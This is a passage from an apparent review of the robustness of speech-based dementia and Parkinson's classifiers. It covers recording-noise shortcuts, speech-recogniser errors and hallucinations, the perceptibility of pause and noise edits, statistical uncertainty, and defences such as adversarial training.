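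If the first version is right, the bit rate explains only part of the result. A classifier that identified those 16 controls perfectly and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC of 16/77 + (61/77 × 0.5), or about 0.60. The team could tell the two kinds of file apart most reliably from frequencies between 14,000 and 16,000 Hz, but the classifiers never received those frequencies, because audio with 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. They would have had to rely on some fainter trace of the compression below that limit.

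The two studies also got different results from uncleaned recordings. Gauder and colleagues tested the non-speech parts of the ADReSSo recordings from before the organisers cleaned them, and describe the results as close to chance. Liu and colleagues got nearly perfect results from uncleaned silences in the same corpus. The organisers' selection of recordings may have removed some of the bias. Gauder and colleagues also appear to have rescaled each recording's measurements to the same average and spread, which would hide a steady hum. Nobody has tested these explanations by running both methods on the same files.

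### Does a classifier use the shortcut?

If a classifier trained only on the silence in recordings scores high, the recordings contain a shortcut. A classifier trained on whole recordings may not use that shortcut, because it can also learn from the speech. To find out what an existing classifier uses, researchers have to change its input and see whether its answer changes.

Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on only the participants' speech from the original Pitt recordings, then tested it on only the interviewer's speech from each session. It classified 83.1% of the participants correctly, compared with 64.1% on Mandarin recordings. The classifier had never trained on an interviewer, so it can't have learned how interviewers behave with patients. It most likely learned something about the recording that both voices shared.

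Other classifiers seem to rely less on the same shortcut. Sun and colleagues trained models on the original Pitt recordings and on a version with less noise, and got similar accuracy on new speakers from each. If the models had relied heavily on background noise, the original recordings should have produced much higher scores, as they did for Liu and colleagues. The models trained on the original recordings also did best on a separate collection, where the Pitt shortcut should have been useless. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues left the underlying speech network unchanged, which limited how far their models could specialise in background noise. Their separate collection has only 56 recordings, so small differences in scores on it are weak evidence.

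The experiment by Kopar and colleagues raises the opposite possibility, that a classifier can be sensitive to noise even when the data show no bias. In the ADReSSo training set, the average SNR was 76.2 dB for controls and 78.5 dB for patients, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.489). Noise still changed more labels than echo did. The team concludes that developers can't assume a classifier is robust just because a measured property of the recordings is similar in both groups.

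That conclusion is sound, but the comparison doesn't rule out a shortcut. SNR varied so much between recordings that the figures are compatible with a true difference of 10 dB between the groups. SNR also measures only how strong the noise is, not what it sounds like. In the experiment with planted kitchen and living-room noise, both groups had exactly the same SNR, and the classifiers still learned to tell the noises apart.

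Echo fits the shortcut explanation better. The team measured it with SRMR, a score that is usually higher when there is less echo. In the training set, patients averaged 8.10 and controls 5.90 (p < 0.001), so the patients' recordings had less echo. If the classifier had learned to associate low echo with Alzheimer's, adding echo should move its predictions towards "healthy", and it did. But echo also fills short pauses with fading sound, which could make a patient seem to hesitate less, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

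Changing a recording is also a limited way to test what a classifier uses. Loud noise can alter the result even if background noise didn't determine the result on the original, much cleaner recording, because the classifier may respond unpredictably to sounds unlike any in its training set.

Noise reduction can also change the results of a model that was not trained on the Pitt recordings. Sun and colleagues used Kimi-Audio, a general audio-language model, to classify the original and noise-reduced versions of all 552 Cookie Theft recordings. Its F1 for patients rose from 0.67 to 0.73 after noise reduction, but its F1 for controls fell from 0.66 to 0.45. These scores imply that the model labelled about 250 of the original recordings as dementia, and about 430 of the noise-reduced ones. At least 170 labels, nearly a third of the total, must therefore have changed, although the words and pauses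 were the same in both versions. The team had not trained the model on either version, so it could not have learned the link between background noise and diagnosis from their experiment.

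## Can a small change alter the transcript and so the diagnosis?

When an Alzheimer's classifier works from an automatic transcript, a change in the sound can affect its diagnosis by changing the transcribed words. For example, if noise from a passing car makes the speech recogniser output "cookie far" when the speaker said "cookie jar", the classifier scores a description that doesn't mention a jar.

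Researchers have found that changes in sound alter transcripts and, separately, that altered transcripts change labels. But as of December 2026, no one appears to have made a small change to a set of recordings, transcribed them again and counted how many labels from a fixed Alzheimer's classifier changed.

### Counting transcription errors

A recogniser can substitute one word for another, insert a word that nobody said, or delete a word that somebody did say. The word error rate (WER) adds up these errors and divides by the number of words spoken:

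WER = (S + I + D) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the boy is reaching for the cookie jar", which is eight words, and the recogniser outputs "the boy reaching for the the cookie far". It has deleted "is", inserted a second "the" and substituted "far" for "jar", so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Because insertions count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%. Soroski and colleagues give the example of a six-word transcript with 30 extra words, which has a WER of 500%.

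The WER gives every word the same weight, but classifiers do not. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* lists the weights in a simple classifier that discards common words such as "is" and "the", then scores the remaining words and two-word phrases. Deleting either "is" or "reaching" from the example adds 12.5 points to the WER. Deleting "is" has no effect on the classifier, but deleting "reaching" removes "reaching" (weight −0.120) and "reaching cookie" (−0.084), which both counted towards "healthy".

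Some of the words that counted most towards Alzheimer's were "going", "tell", "happening" and "picture". The paper treats them as signs of vague speech, but they may come from the examiner, like some of the sensitive pauses in the WavBERT study. A standard instruction for this task is "tell me everything you see going on in this picture". Without its common words, that becomes "tell going picture", and both "tell going" and "going picture" are on the paper's list of Alzheimer's phrases. If these words do come from the examiner, a patient's score depends partly on whether the recogniser transcribes the examiner's speech.

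### Why missing words do the most damage

In *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2020) added errors to 409 manual transcripts from DementiaBank, one kind at a time. They deleted random words, replaced words with similar-sounding common ones, or inserted the word most likely to come next. Their classifier was a small neural network that used 507 measurements of language and sound.

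With errors in 40% of the words, deletions lowered the F1 score by more than 10%, substitutions by 6.3% and insertions by 2.8%. The team traced the difference to grammar. Of the 18 measurements that correlated much more strongly with deletions than with other errors, 15 described sentence structure or how the speaker linked words. Deleting a verb disrupts a sentence's structure, which often stays roughly intact after an extra word or a likely substitute. The classifier also relied slightly more on these measurements of grammar than on those of vocabulary.

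These experiments involved large changes, but they were a mild test of insertions because the added words were the most predictable ones. Using transcripts from a real speech recogniser of the time lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, and more than half of the recogniser's errors were deletions.

Deletions also shorten the transcript, and length alone can help predict the diagnosis. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) found that word count and age alone gave up to 73% accuracy on ADReSS. Since the ADReSS groups are matched for age, word count probably provided most of the predictive information.

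When a speech recogniser misses a word, it can add a false pause as well as change the transcript. Rohanian, Hough and Purver (2021), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition Using Acoustic, Lexical, Disfluency and Speech Pause Features*, measured each pause from the end of one transcribed word to the start of the next, and counted gaps of 0.5 seconds or more. Suppose "is" lasts 0.15 seconds and has a gap of 0.2 seconds on either side. Neither gap counts as a pause. If the recogniser misses "is", the system finds a single gap of 0.55 seconds, which does count, although the speaker never stopped for that long.

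### When a stable answer is a fault

Novikova (2021), in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*, trained BERT on the ADReSS transcripts and then altered the 48 test transcripts. BERT was 83% accurate on the originals. When up to 40% of the words were replaced with words of similar meaning, accuracy was 81–83% if a language model chose the replacements and 75–77% if they came from a dictionary of synonyms. Novikova calls this robust because none of the falls was statistically significant. However, a fall from 83% to 75% means four more errors in 48, and only large effects can reach significance in a test set this small.

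Novikova also removed content that clinicians consider important. Deleting every "um" and "uh" changed no result. Deleting the people, places, objects and actions that a good description of the picture should mention lowered accuracy only to 81%, a difference of one error. Novikova concluded that BERT was not sensitive enough to clinically relevant information.

BERT was more sensitive to content than its accuracy suggests. Before the deletions, it labelled 19 of the 24 patients and 21 of the 24 controls correctly. Afterwards, it labelled 23 patients and 16 controls correctly. The total number of correct labels fell only from 40 to 39, but at least nine of the 48 labels changed. Most of the changes were towards "Alzheimer's", as one would expect for emptier descriptions.

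Even so, 16 controls kept the label "healthy" after their descriptions had lost nearly everything that made them good descriptions. A label should stay the same when a speaker says "kid" instead of "boy", because the description is just as good, but it should change when the boy, the stool and the cookie jar all disappear. If it doesn't, it must depend on something else, such as sentence structure or text length. Such a classifier would look robust in a test with noisy transcripts only because it made little use of the content that the noise destroyed.

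### What newer recognisers change

Both studies are old and recognisers have since improved a great deal, but the choice of recogniser still affects the result. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, switching from the "base" to the "small" version of Whisper raised the balanced accuracy of one simple classifier from 73.5% to 78.5% and of another from 74.9% to 77.6%. The recordings and the method were the same, but the classifiers were retrained on each version's transcripts, so these figures don't measure how many labels would change if a clinic updated the recogniser and kept the classifier.

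However, a lower WER does not guarantee better detection. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) transcribed ADReSS with 18 recognisers, each in its original form and after retraining on similar recordings, and trained a classifier on BERT's representation of each set of transcripts. The table gives some results, averaged over ten runs.

| Transcripts | WER | Detection accuracy |
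|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | 81.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (smallest version), original | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (smallest version), retrained | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| Whisper large-v2, retrained | 28.7% | 84.6% |
| Whisper large-v3, retrained | 26.4% | 79.2% |

Transcripts from the recogniser with the fewest errors led to worse detection than transcripts from one with twice as many. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors can help detection because they differ between patients and healthy people. Compared with manual transcripts, the automatic transcripts of patients had fewer words, shorter sentences and more repetition, which exaggerated real signs of the disease. The evidence that errors help is weak, since using the best automatic transcripts instead of the manual ones increased the number of correctly classified recordings by less than two out of 48. But if a classifier does learn to associate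 recognition errors with the disease, noise that makes the recogniser miss a healthy person's words could lead the classifier to label that person as ill.

Speech recognisers still make more errors on patients' speech. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper had an average word error rate of 32% for adults with dementia and about 12% for healthy adults. Patients spoke more slowly and quietly, and slower speech, quieter speech and a larger share of pauses were all associated with more errors. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested three recognisers on German speech and found the fewest errors for healthy speakers, more for people with mild cognitive impairment and the most for those with dementia.

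Other errors make patients look healthier. *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants* warns that recognisers such as Whisper tend to tidy up repetitions, wrong words and pauses. The detection system in *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) therefore uses CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that keeps "um" and "uh".

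### Text that nobody said

Whisper sometimes adds fluent sentences to a transcript when the speaker is silent. In one recording described in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the speaker trailed off in the middle of the Cinderella story, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury, and the rest had no speech impairment. Whisper added text that nobody had said in 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others.

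Silence seems to be part of the cause. Stretches without speech took up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia but only 15% of the others. Mei, Choi and colleagues analysed longer recordings from the same collection in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026). In their statistical model, each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of time without speech raised the odds of invented text by about 24%, with other factors held constant. Of the 56 cases they confirmed by hand, 53 came from people with aphasia.

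Mei and colleagues also made small edits to some of the recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence. These edits caused further inventions, 85 in recordings from people with aphasia and 65 in the others. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that editing a pause in a recording can change the words in its transcript. However, the team did not run the transcripts through a classifier, and the added silence was longer than most natural pauses.

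The transcripts in both studies date from 2023, and Whisper has since changed. When Koenecke and colleagues retested their 187 problem recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text. But Whisper can still invent text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), retraining lowered the rate of invented text on silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, but on real recordings without voices the rate fell only from 99.9% to 47.8%. The second result is more relevant to pauses, because they contain room noise.

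*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper invented noticeably more text when a file was longer than 30 seconds, the most audio it processes at once. A typical Cookie Theft description is more than twice that long.

Koenecke and colleagues found no such invented text when they ran the problem recordings through five competing services. That contrast may no longer hold, because every recogniser tested in *HALAS* (2026) invented text, at rates between 21.4% and 43.8%. Those rates apply to that set of recordings, not to speech in general.

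Published studies of dementia speech describe transcription errors but do not report how often they occur. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper wrote nothing for some quiet speakers with dementia and invented text when it could not make out their speech. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, a Whisper-based program occasionally wrote loops such as "the boy the boy the boy the boy" and found words in background chatter. The researchers corrected these errors by hand, but an automatic system would leave them in the transcript. Since repetition is a recognised sign of Alzheimer's, such a loop could count as a symptom.

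### Ruined words, surviving diagnosis

A classifier that works directly on the audio does not depend on the transcript. In a reading task recorded by Soroski and colleagues, most of the measurements came from the audio, and correcting the automatic transcripts by hand made no significant difference to detection. For picture descriptions, where the measurements came from the text, the same corrections raised the AUC of four classifiers by 0.06 to 0.07.

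In their July 2026 privacy study, Kenne and colleagues tested a much more extreme case, with noise loud enough to raise Whisper's WER to 1.00. Dementia detectors that received no words kept an F1 of about 0.78. They used numbers describing the speaker's voice, along with average pitch, average loudness, the number of pauses and the share of time spent voicing sounds.

Ordinary random noise had a similar effect, with a WER of 0.74 to 0.92 and an F1 of 0.75 to 0.78. But the noise probably did not cause all of those errors. The paper reports no WER for the unaltered recordings, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, the original versions of Whisper had a WER of 0.45 to 0.63 on unaltered ADReSS recordings.

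The F1 of 0.78 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the paper's precision and recall suggest that it was calculated for the dementia group alone. Labelling every recording "dementia" would then score about 0.72, if the test set had the same mix of speakers as the whole corpus. The AUC, which reached 0.87, is better evidence that the detectors could still tell the groups apart, although the difference in noise between the groups may have helped them.

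The experiment makes it plausible that software can detect dementia without intelligible words. Kenne and colleagues never gave the ruined transcripts to a text classifier, so the experiment does not directly compare sound with text. It also does not show that sound-based classifiers are safer, since far fainter noise defeated the Parkinson's classifiers that Amiri and Kodrasi attacked directly.

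## How small are these changes, and how certain are the measured falls?

Two teams called their changes small for different reasons, and neither ran a listening test. Zhu and colleagues called an edit small because it altered a single punctuation mark in a transcript. Amiri and Kodrasi called their noise imperceptible because the altered recordings barely differed from the originals on four computer measures.

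### What the quality measures compare

All four measures divide the original and altered recordings into short stretches, compare each stretch with its counterpart, and combine the results into one score.

STOI splits speech into 15 frequency bands and tracks how the strength of each band rises and falls over about 0.4 seconds. The score is close to 1 if the altered recording follows the same pattern as the original. A high score means that the speech is intelligible, but people can understand speech perfectly well through an audible hiss. STOI also skips stretches where the original is nearly silent and ignores frequencies above about 4,300 Hz, although Amiri and Kodrasi's noise would be easiest to detect in those pauses and high frequencies.

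PESQ comes from telephone engineering and uses a model of human hearing to estimate how loud each part of the sound would seem. Frequency-weighted segmental SNR gives more weight to the frequency bands that matter most for understanding speech. Like STOI, it therefore indicates how clear the speech is better than it indicates whether anyone could hear the noise.

The measures are little help in judging an edited pause. Suppose someone inserts 0.4 seconds of silence after "is" in "the mother is washing dishes". Everything after that point arrives 0.4 seconds late. STOI, cepstral distance and segmental SNR compare the recordings stretch by stretch, so they would match "washing" with silence and indicate severe damage, although every word sounds the same as before. PESQ might show almost no change, because it first lines the recordings up to allow for delays like those in telephone networks.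 A listener's reaction could be quite different from either result.

### The smallest change in a pause that people notice

Stifelman (1994) reviewed experiments on the smallest difference in duration that people can detect. It was between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds for sounds lasting 0.03 to 0.3 seconds, and 0.069 seconds for sounds of 0.6 seconds, the longest in the review. These experiments used tones and other non-speech sounds, so they are only a rough guide to pauses, but they suggest that the smallest detectable change in a half-second pause is about 0.06 seconds.

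A listener would therefore probably not notice a pause stretched from 0.48 to 0.52 seconds, even when comparing the two versions directly. Under Yuan and colleagues' scheme, that change turns a comma into a full stop.

Most of the edits in the WavBERT attack would need a much larger change to the sound, because the search could put a full stop between any two words. According to research cited in *How Pause Duration Influences Impressions of English Speech*, the pauses that go with commas and full stops last from about 0.3 seconds to 1 second or longer. People can detect shorter silences when they listen for them. In *Detecting Silent Pauses in Speech*, listeners had to spot pauses of 0.2 seconds inside the last word of a sentence, and their brains began to respond within about an eighth of a second.

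People detect pauses less reliably in ordinary conversation. In *Human Pause Detection in Spontaneous Speech in an Online Experiment*, Trouvain and Werner (2021) played German conversations to 12 phonetics students, who pressed a key whenever they heard a pause. Each student missed between 6 and 41 of the 89 pauses, or 23% on average. They rarely missed breath pauses, which averaged 0.84 seconds, but often missed hesitations, which averaged 0.46 seconds. This fits Duez's finding in *Perception of silent pauses in continuous speech* (1985) that listeners identify longer pauses more often.

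Trouvain and Werner also cut the silence out of the hesitations. In about a quarter of these cases, the students still reported a pause, sometimes because the speaker had drawn out the syllable before the cut. The researchers write that the cuts did not sound unnatural, although the students were only asked to mark pauses.

A doctor who hears a half-second pause after "is" therefore has no reason to think that someone put it there, whereas added noise seems out of place as soon as it is audible. To judge a pause edit, researchers would need to ask whether the speech still sounds natural. Lövgren and van Doorn (2005), in *Influence of manipulation of short silent pause duration on speech fluency*, used a method that would suit this, lengthening the silences in fluent speech to about 2, 4 and 7.5 times their original length to study how fluent the result seemed to listeners.

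Researchers also disagree about what counts as a pause. *Non-native speaker pause patterns closely correspond to those of native speakers* notes that the minimum length ranges from 0.005 to 0.4 seconds in published studies. Inserting 0.2 seconds of silence would add a pause under some of these definitions but not others.

### How much one person's pauses vary

A person who describes a picture twice won't pause the same way both times. *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* (van den Berg, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation in 50 people with an average age of 68. The participants recorded themselves at home on five days and repeated the whole programme two to three weeks later.

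The team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of a measurement's variation that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 1 if each person gets the same result every time, and close to 0 if a person's first result doesn't help predict the second. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value of at least 0.75 is good.

The average pitch of the voice reached an ICC of 0.75 with one recording. Average pause length needed five recordings to reach 0.75 when participants described a new picture each day. When they described the same picture every day, its ICC was still below 0.5 after the team averaged two recordings. Some other pause measures were steadier, including the number of pauses of one to two seconds, which needed only two recordings with new pictures.

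The ICC gives an idea of how far one person's result typically moves. If σ is the standard deviation across the group, the difference between two recordings of the same person has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2(1 − ICC))

With an ICC of 0.5, the typical change between two recordings of the same person equals σ, one standard deviation. Research cited by Khanna and colleagues found that patients' pauses are about 1.2 standard deviations longer than controls', so a healthy person's average pause length could easily change by most of that amount from one recording to the next. Some of this change may come from the equipment and surroundings, since van den Berg's team could not control background noise or the distance to the tablet.

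Other studies also found that people's speech varies a good deal. Stegmann, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications*, recorded 22 healthy people daily for a week, as well as patients with motor neurone disease or frontotemporal dementia. Cummins, White and colleagues (2025), in *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, report that the repeatability of those measures was well below acceptable limits for clinical use. Tiredness, mood, hydration and practice can change how a person speaks. So can the task. *A Methodological Approach to Quantifying Silent Pauses, Speech Rate, and Articulation Rate* found that healthy people paused more, and for longer, when telling a personal story than when describing a picture.

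The words people use vary as well. *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* compared 16 word-based measures across three picture descriptions and found an average correlation of about 0.65 in people both with and without mild cognitive impairment. *What is the retest reliability of computationally extractable speech and language markers?* found low repeatability for measures of meaning, grammar and amount of speech, even when people described the same pictures again. Acoustic measures were much steadier over the four sessions, as was a combination of several BERT-based measures of meaning, which had an ICC of 0.76. The result for the combination suggests that a classifier using many measures together may be more stable than any one of them.

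A single pause edit is small next to this natural variation. If a description has 40 pauses averaging 0.6 seconds, adding one of 0.4 seconds lowers the average to 0.595 seconds. The same speaker's average would probably change by more than that the next day. However, the attacker chooses where to add the pause, whereas a natural pause would fall there only by chance.

These studies measured features of speech and did not count how often a classifier's label changed, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that a group's scores follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, and that the scores from two recordings of the same person have a correlation of r. The share of people who get two different labels is then arccos(r)/π, which is 14% for a correlation of 0.9, 23% for 0.75 and 33% for 0.5. The share would be lower on a benchmark, where most patients and controls score far from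 the threshold. But among borderline cases, repeating the recording could change more labels than the one-edit attack on WavBERT did.

### How certain is the fall in accuracy?

WavBERT's accuracy fell from about 83% to about 71% after one edit, or from roughly 59 to 50 correct labels on 71 test recordings. Testing 71 other people from the same population would have given somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval, calculated with a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, shows how different they might plausibly be. The table uses the Wilson method, which works well for small samples.

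| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavBERT, correct before the attack | 59 of 71 | 83% | 73–90% |
| WavBERT, correct after one edit | 50 of 71 | 70% | 59–80% |
| WavBERT, net loss of correct labels | 9 of 71 | 13% | 7–22% |
| Parkinson's wav2vec 2.0 classifier, correct before the attack | 83 of 100 | 83% | 74–89% |
| HuBERT, first layer, labels changed by computer-generated noise | 85 of 166 | 51% | 44–59% |
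| HuBERT, first layer, labels changed by simulated echo | 13 of 166 | 8% | 5–13% |

The team tested the same 71 recordings twice, so the third row is the relevant one. It is based on the nine labels that went from right to wrong, and gives a plausible range of 7 to 22 percentage points for the fall among similar speakers. The first two intervals overlap, but that would be a reason to suspect luck only if the team had tested two separate groups of people.

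There was also never much doubt about the direction of the change. Suppose a classifier gets a recording's label right when it gives the true label a probability above 0.5. An attack that only lowers this probability can't correct a wrong label, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. A test of whether the fall could be due to chance is therefore the wrong one to use.

In rare cases, the attack can correct a wrong label from WavBERT, because the search lowers the raw output for the true label and ignores the other output. For example, if a patient with Alzheimer's has an "Alzheimer's" output of 0.9 and a "healthy" output of 1.0, the label is wrong. An edit that lowers these outputs to 0.8 and 0.7 satisfies the search but corrects the label. Any such cases would make the measured fall smaller than the number of labels the attack reversed.

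The fall therefore did happen for these recordings and these models, but how large it would be for other people and other classifiers remains uncertain. Zhu and colleagues averaged over ten trained models, which reduces the effect of chance in training but doesn't add any speakers. Treating the 710 predictions as 710 separate people would give a margin of about 3 points either side of 83%, when the real margin is about 9.

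The same caution applies to Amiri and Kodrasi's Parkinson's study. They report an accuracy of 82.6 ± 3.0% for their wav2vec 2.0 classifier, but the 3.0 is the standard deviation over five training runs. With 100 speakers, the confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Accuracy under attack was below 50%, so the sample size doesn't cast doubt on the fall.

These intervals describe what might happen with more speakers like those in the test set, but they don't account for a change of language, clinic or microphone.

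### Worst-case, random and natural change

An attack measures something close to the worst case. A random test measures the average case, because it selects a permitted change without using the classifier's output. If only one permitted edit to a transcript is harmful, the transcript fails a perfect worst-case test but nearly always passes a random one.

Zhu and colleagues could have worked out the average case for WavBERT with almost no extra work. The first round of the search already ran the model on every version of the transcript with a single edit, so they would only have had to count how many of those versions changed the label.

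Natural changes differ from random ones because people don't pause at random places, and the sounds in a clinic are not a random sample of all possible sounds. Video-call software can also change a recording. Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*, warn that its noise reduction and compression may affect which sound measurements researchers can trust. To measure natural change, researchers have to record the same people more than once, in the conditions where they expect to use the classifier. Saunders and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for how much speech this requires.

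The audible noise that Kopar and colleagues added falls between random and natural change. They didn't choose it to mislead the classifier, but the noise levels they set may not match those in a real clinic.

### Why the results don't fit on one graph

These results can't easily be plotted on one graph of accuracy against the size of the change, because the studies measured size differently. Zhu and colleagues counted edits, Amiri and Kodrasi used the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, and Kopar and colleagues used both SNR and the reverberation times of rooms. A higher number means a larger change for edits and reverberation, but a smaller one for SNR.

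The sizes of these changes can't all be compared in decibels, because the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an inserted pause depends mainly on where the pause is. The noise would be the difference between the edited recording and the original. A pause near the beginning shifts nearly all the speech, so the difference contains both the original speech and a delayed copy of it. That has about twice the power of the speech, which gives an SNR of about −3 dB. If the same pause comes when only 5% of the recording is left, the SNR is about 10 dB.

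The number of edits is hard to compare between recordings because one edit is a larger change to a 40-word description than to a 200-word one. Edits per 100 words would be a fairer unit.

Noise and pauses could be compared by the share of listeners who can pick out the altered recording. Schwarzer and colleagues measured this for noise, and researchers could run the same test with pauses. The comparison would show which kind of change harms Alzheimer's detection more before people notice it, but not whether listeners who notice a pause find it suspicious.

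### What a full curve would include

For each kind of change, a useful graph would show accuracy at several strengths, starting from zero, with one line for the most damaging changes and another for random changes of the same size. A large gap between the lines would mean that the classifier is mainly at risk from a deliberate attacker, while a small gap would mean that ordinary accidents are nearly as harmful. Amiri and Kodrasi came closest to testing such a range of strengths, with 11 noise levels from 0 to 100 dB.

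The graph should also show results for patients and healthy speakers separately. On the ADReSSo test set, a classifier that labels 50 people correctly could be right about 25 in each group, or about all 35 patients and only 15 of the 36 healthy speakers. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, but in the second the classifier labels more than half of the healthy speakers as ill.

Each point needs an interval based on the number of people. Researchers can calculate one by drawing 71 speakers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and working out the fall in accuracy for that group. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the falls. Each time they draw a speaker, they have to include that speaker's original and altered results from all ten models, or the interval will be wrong.

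With test sets this small, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide. If a classifier labels 29 of 35 patients correctly, the interval runs from 67% to 92%. Narrowing it to about 3 points either side would take around 600 patients, and measuring accuracy on healthy speakers as precisely would take a similar number of them.

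## Which defences have been tried, and do they work?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have shown that any defence protects an Alzheimer's speech classifier from a deliberate attack. The standard defence against computed noise is to train the classifier on recordings that contain it. Amiri and Kodrasi tried this on one of their Parkinson's classifiers, and its accuracy under attack remained very low. Zhu and colleagues trained WavBERT on edited transcripts but did not attack the retrained models. Other methods reduce errors from ordinary background noise, but their developers did not test them against computed noise.

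### Training on attacked recordings

Ordinary training looks for model weights that make the average error on the training recordings small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even when an attacker has altered every recording as harmfully as the limit allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training recordings. The other symbols are as before. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the noise δ that causes the largest error. The developer solves the minimum outside by choosing weights that make this error as small as possible.

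As an invented example, suppose one set of weights gives an average error of 0.3 on unaltered recordings and 2.5 on the worst permitted versions, while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Ordinary training minimises the error on unaltered recordings, so it would favour the first set. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst permitted versions, so it would favour the second, although the classifier would then do worse on unaltered recordings.

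Nobody can calculate exactly which noise would be most harmful to a large network, so developers run an attack and use the most harmful noise it finds. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a study of software that recognises emotion in music, describes a typical procedure. The researchers trained the model on a batch of clean recordings, attacked the same batch, and then trained the model on the attacked versions. This takes a lot of computing, because a ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations for every batch. It required too much computing for Amiri and Kodrasi to use on their wav2vec 2.0 classifier, so they tested the defence only on the convolutional network.

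In one study, researchers retrained the detection network with noise at 60 dB, then computed new noise to attack the retrained version. Reusing the old noise would have been too easy a test, since it might have failed only because the network's weights had changed. Under attack, the retrained network was more accurate overall than the original, but its accuracy was still very low, and it was less accurate than the original on clean speech. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values.

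Amiri and Kodrasi suggest that wrong labels, weak models or small datasets could explain the failure, but did not test these explanations. Some labels may be wrong because the network learns from half-second clips, and every clip from a patient is labelled "Parkinson's" even though some may sound healthy. The network also has only two layers of filters, which may be too few to separate the groups by a safe margin. It trained on just 80 speakers in each round of cross-validation, so it may have learned to resist noise on those voices but not on new ones.

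Larger datasets have not solved the problem in other fields. *TransferBreaker* (2026) cites results for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The best ordinary models label about 87.8% of clean test pictures correctly, while the best robust models label about 77.0% correctly when the pictures are clean and 57.7% under attack.

Adversarial training does not always make a model worse on clean data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), both networks tested recognised clean recordings better after it. The training noise may have stopped them from relying on accidental details. Amiri and Kodrasi's network did not improve on clean recordings.

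An easier goal for a developer is to stop noise computed on one model from working on another. This would help a company that keeps its own model private but builds it on a public network. *TransferBreaker* takes this approach for speech recognition. It reduced the transfer of attacks between models, but the word error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. No one appears to have tried it on a disease classifier.

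### Training with background noise

Amiri and Kodrasi also trained the convolutional network on speech with ordinary background noise, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. They used six kinds of noise, including a café, a kitchen and a city street, and trained a separate model for each at an SNR of 15 dB. They then tested each model on speech with the same kind of noise, before and after adding computed noise at 60 dB.

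Without the attack, the models labelled 65–71% of speakers correctly, compared with 76.6% for the original network on clean speech. Under attack, they labelled 0.2–3.4% correctly. The model trained with living-room noise was the most accurate without the attack, at 70.6%, and the least accurate under it, at 0.2%, or one correct label across five runs of 100 speakers each.

The models had learned to tolerate background noise with about 178 times the amplitude of the computed noise that made them fail. Most of the effect of background noise cancels out, so a model can learn to tolerate it without becoming any less sensitive to small changes that all push the score the same way.

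### Methods designed for ordinary noise

A clinic can't predict every sound its recordings will contain, so Amiri and Kodrasi, in *Test-Time Adaptation for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection in Noisy Environments*, adjusted the classifier to each recording just before labelling it. Their software finds short stretches without speech in the new recording, repeats them to make a longer piece of noise, and adds this to recordings from people whose diagnosis is already known. It then trains the classifier on these noisy recordings for one pass and uses it to label the new one.

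They tested this on the same Parkinson's recordings, with noise between 5 and 22.5 dB. It improved the accuracy of both the convolutional network and the wav2vec 2.0 classifier, even when the models had already been trained with noise. The stretches without speech had a median length of only 18.6 milliseconds, but adding one second of noise at each end of the recording gave similar results.

A short sample of fan noise is enough because the hum stays much the same throughout the recording. Noise computed for an attack changes from moment to moment with the speech, so a sample from one gap is little help in predicting the noise a second later. Adjusting the weights might still disrupt an attack, but an attacker who knew the procedure could account for that.

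Another method removes shortcuts from the training data, such as the background noises that Amiri and Kodrasi deliberately added to their Parkinson's recordings. They extracted noise from each group's recordings and added it to the other group's, so that every recording contained both noises. They also adjusted each noise to be equally loud, relative to the speech, in both groups.

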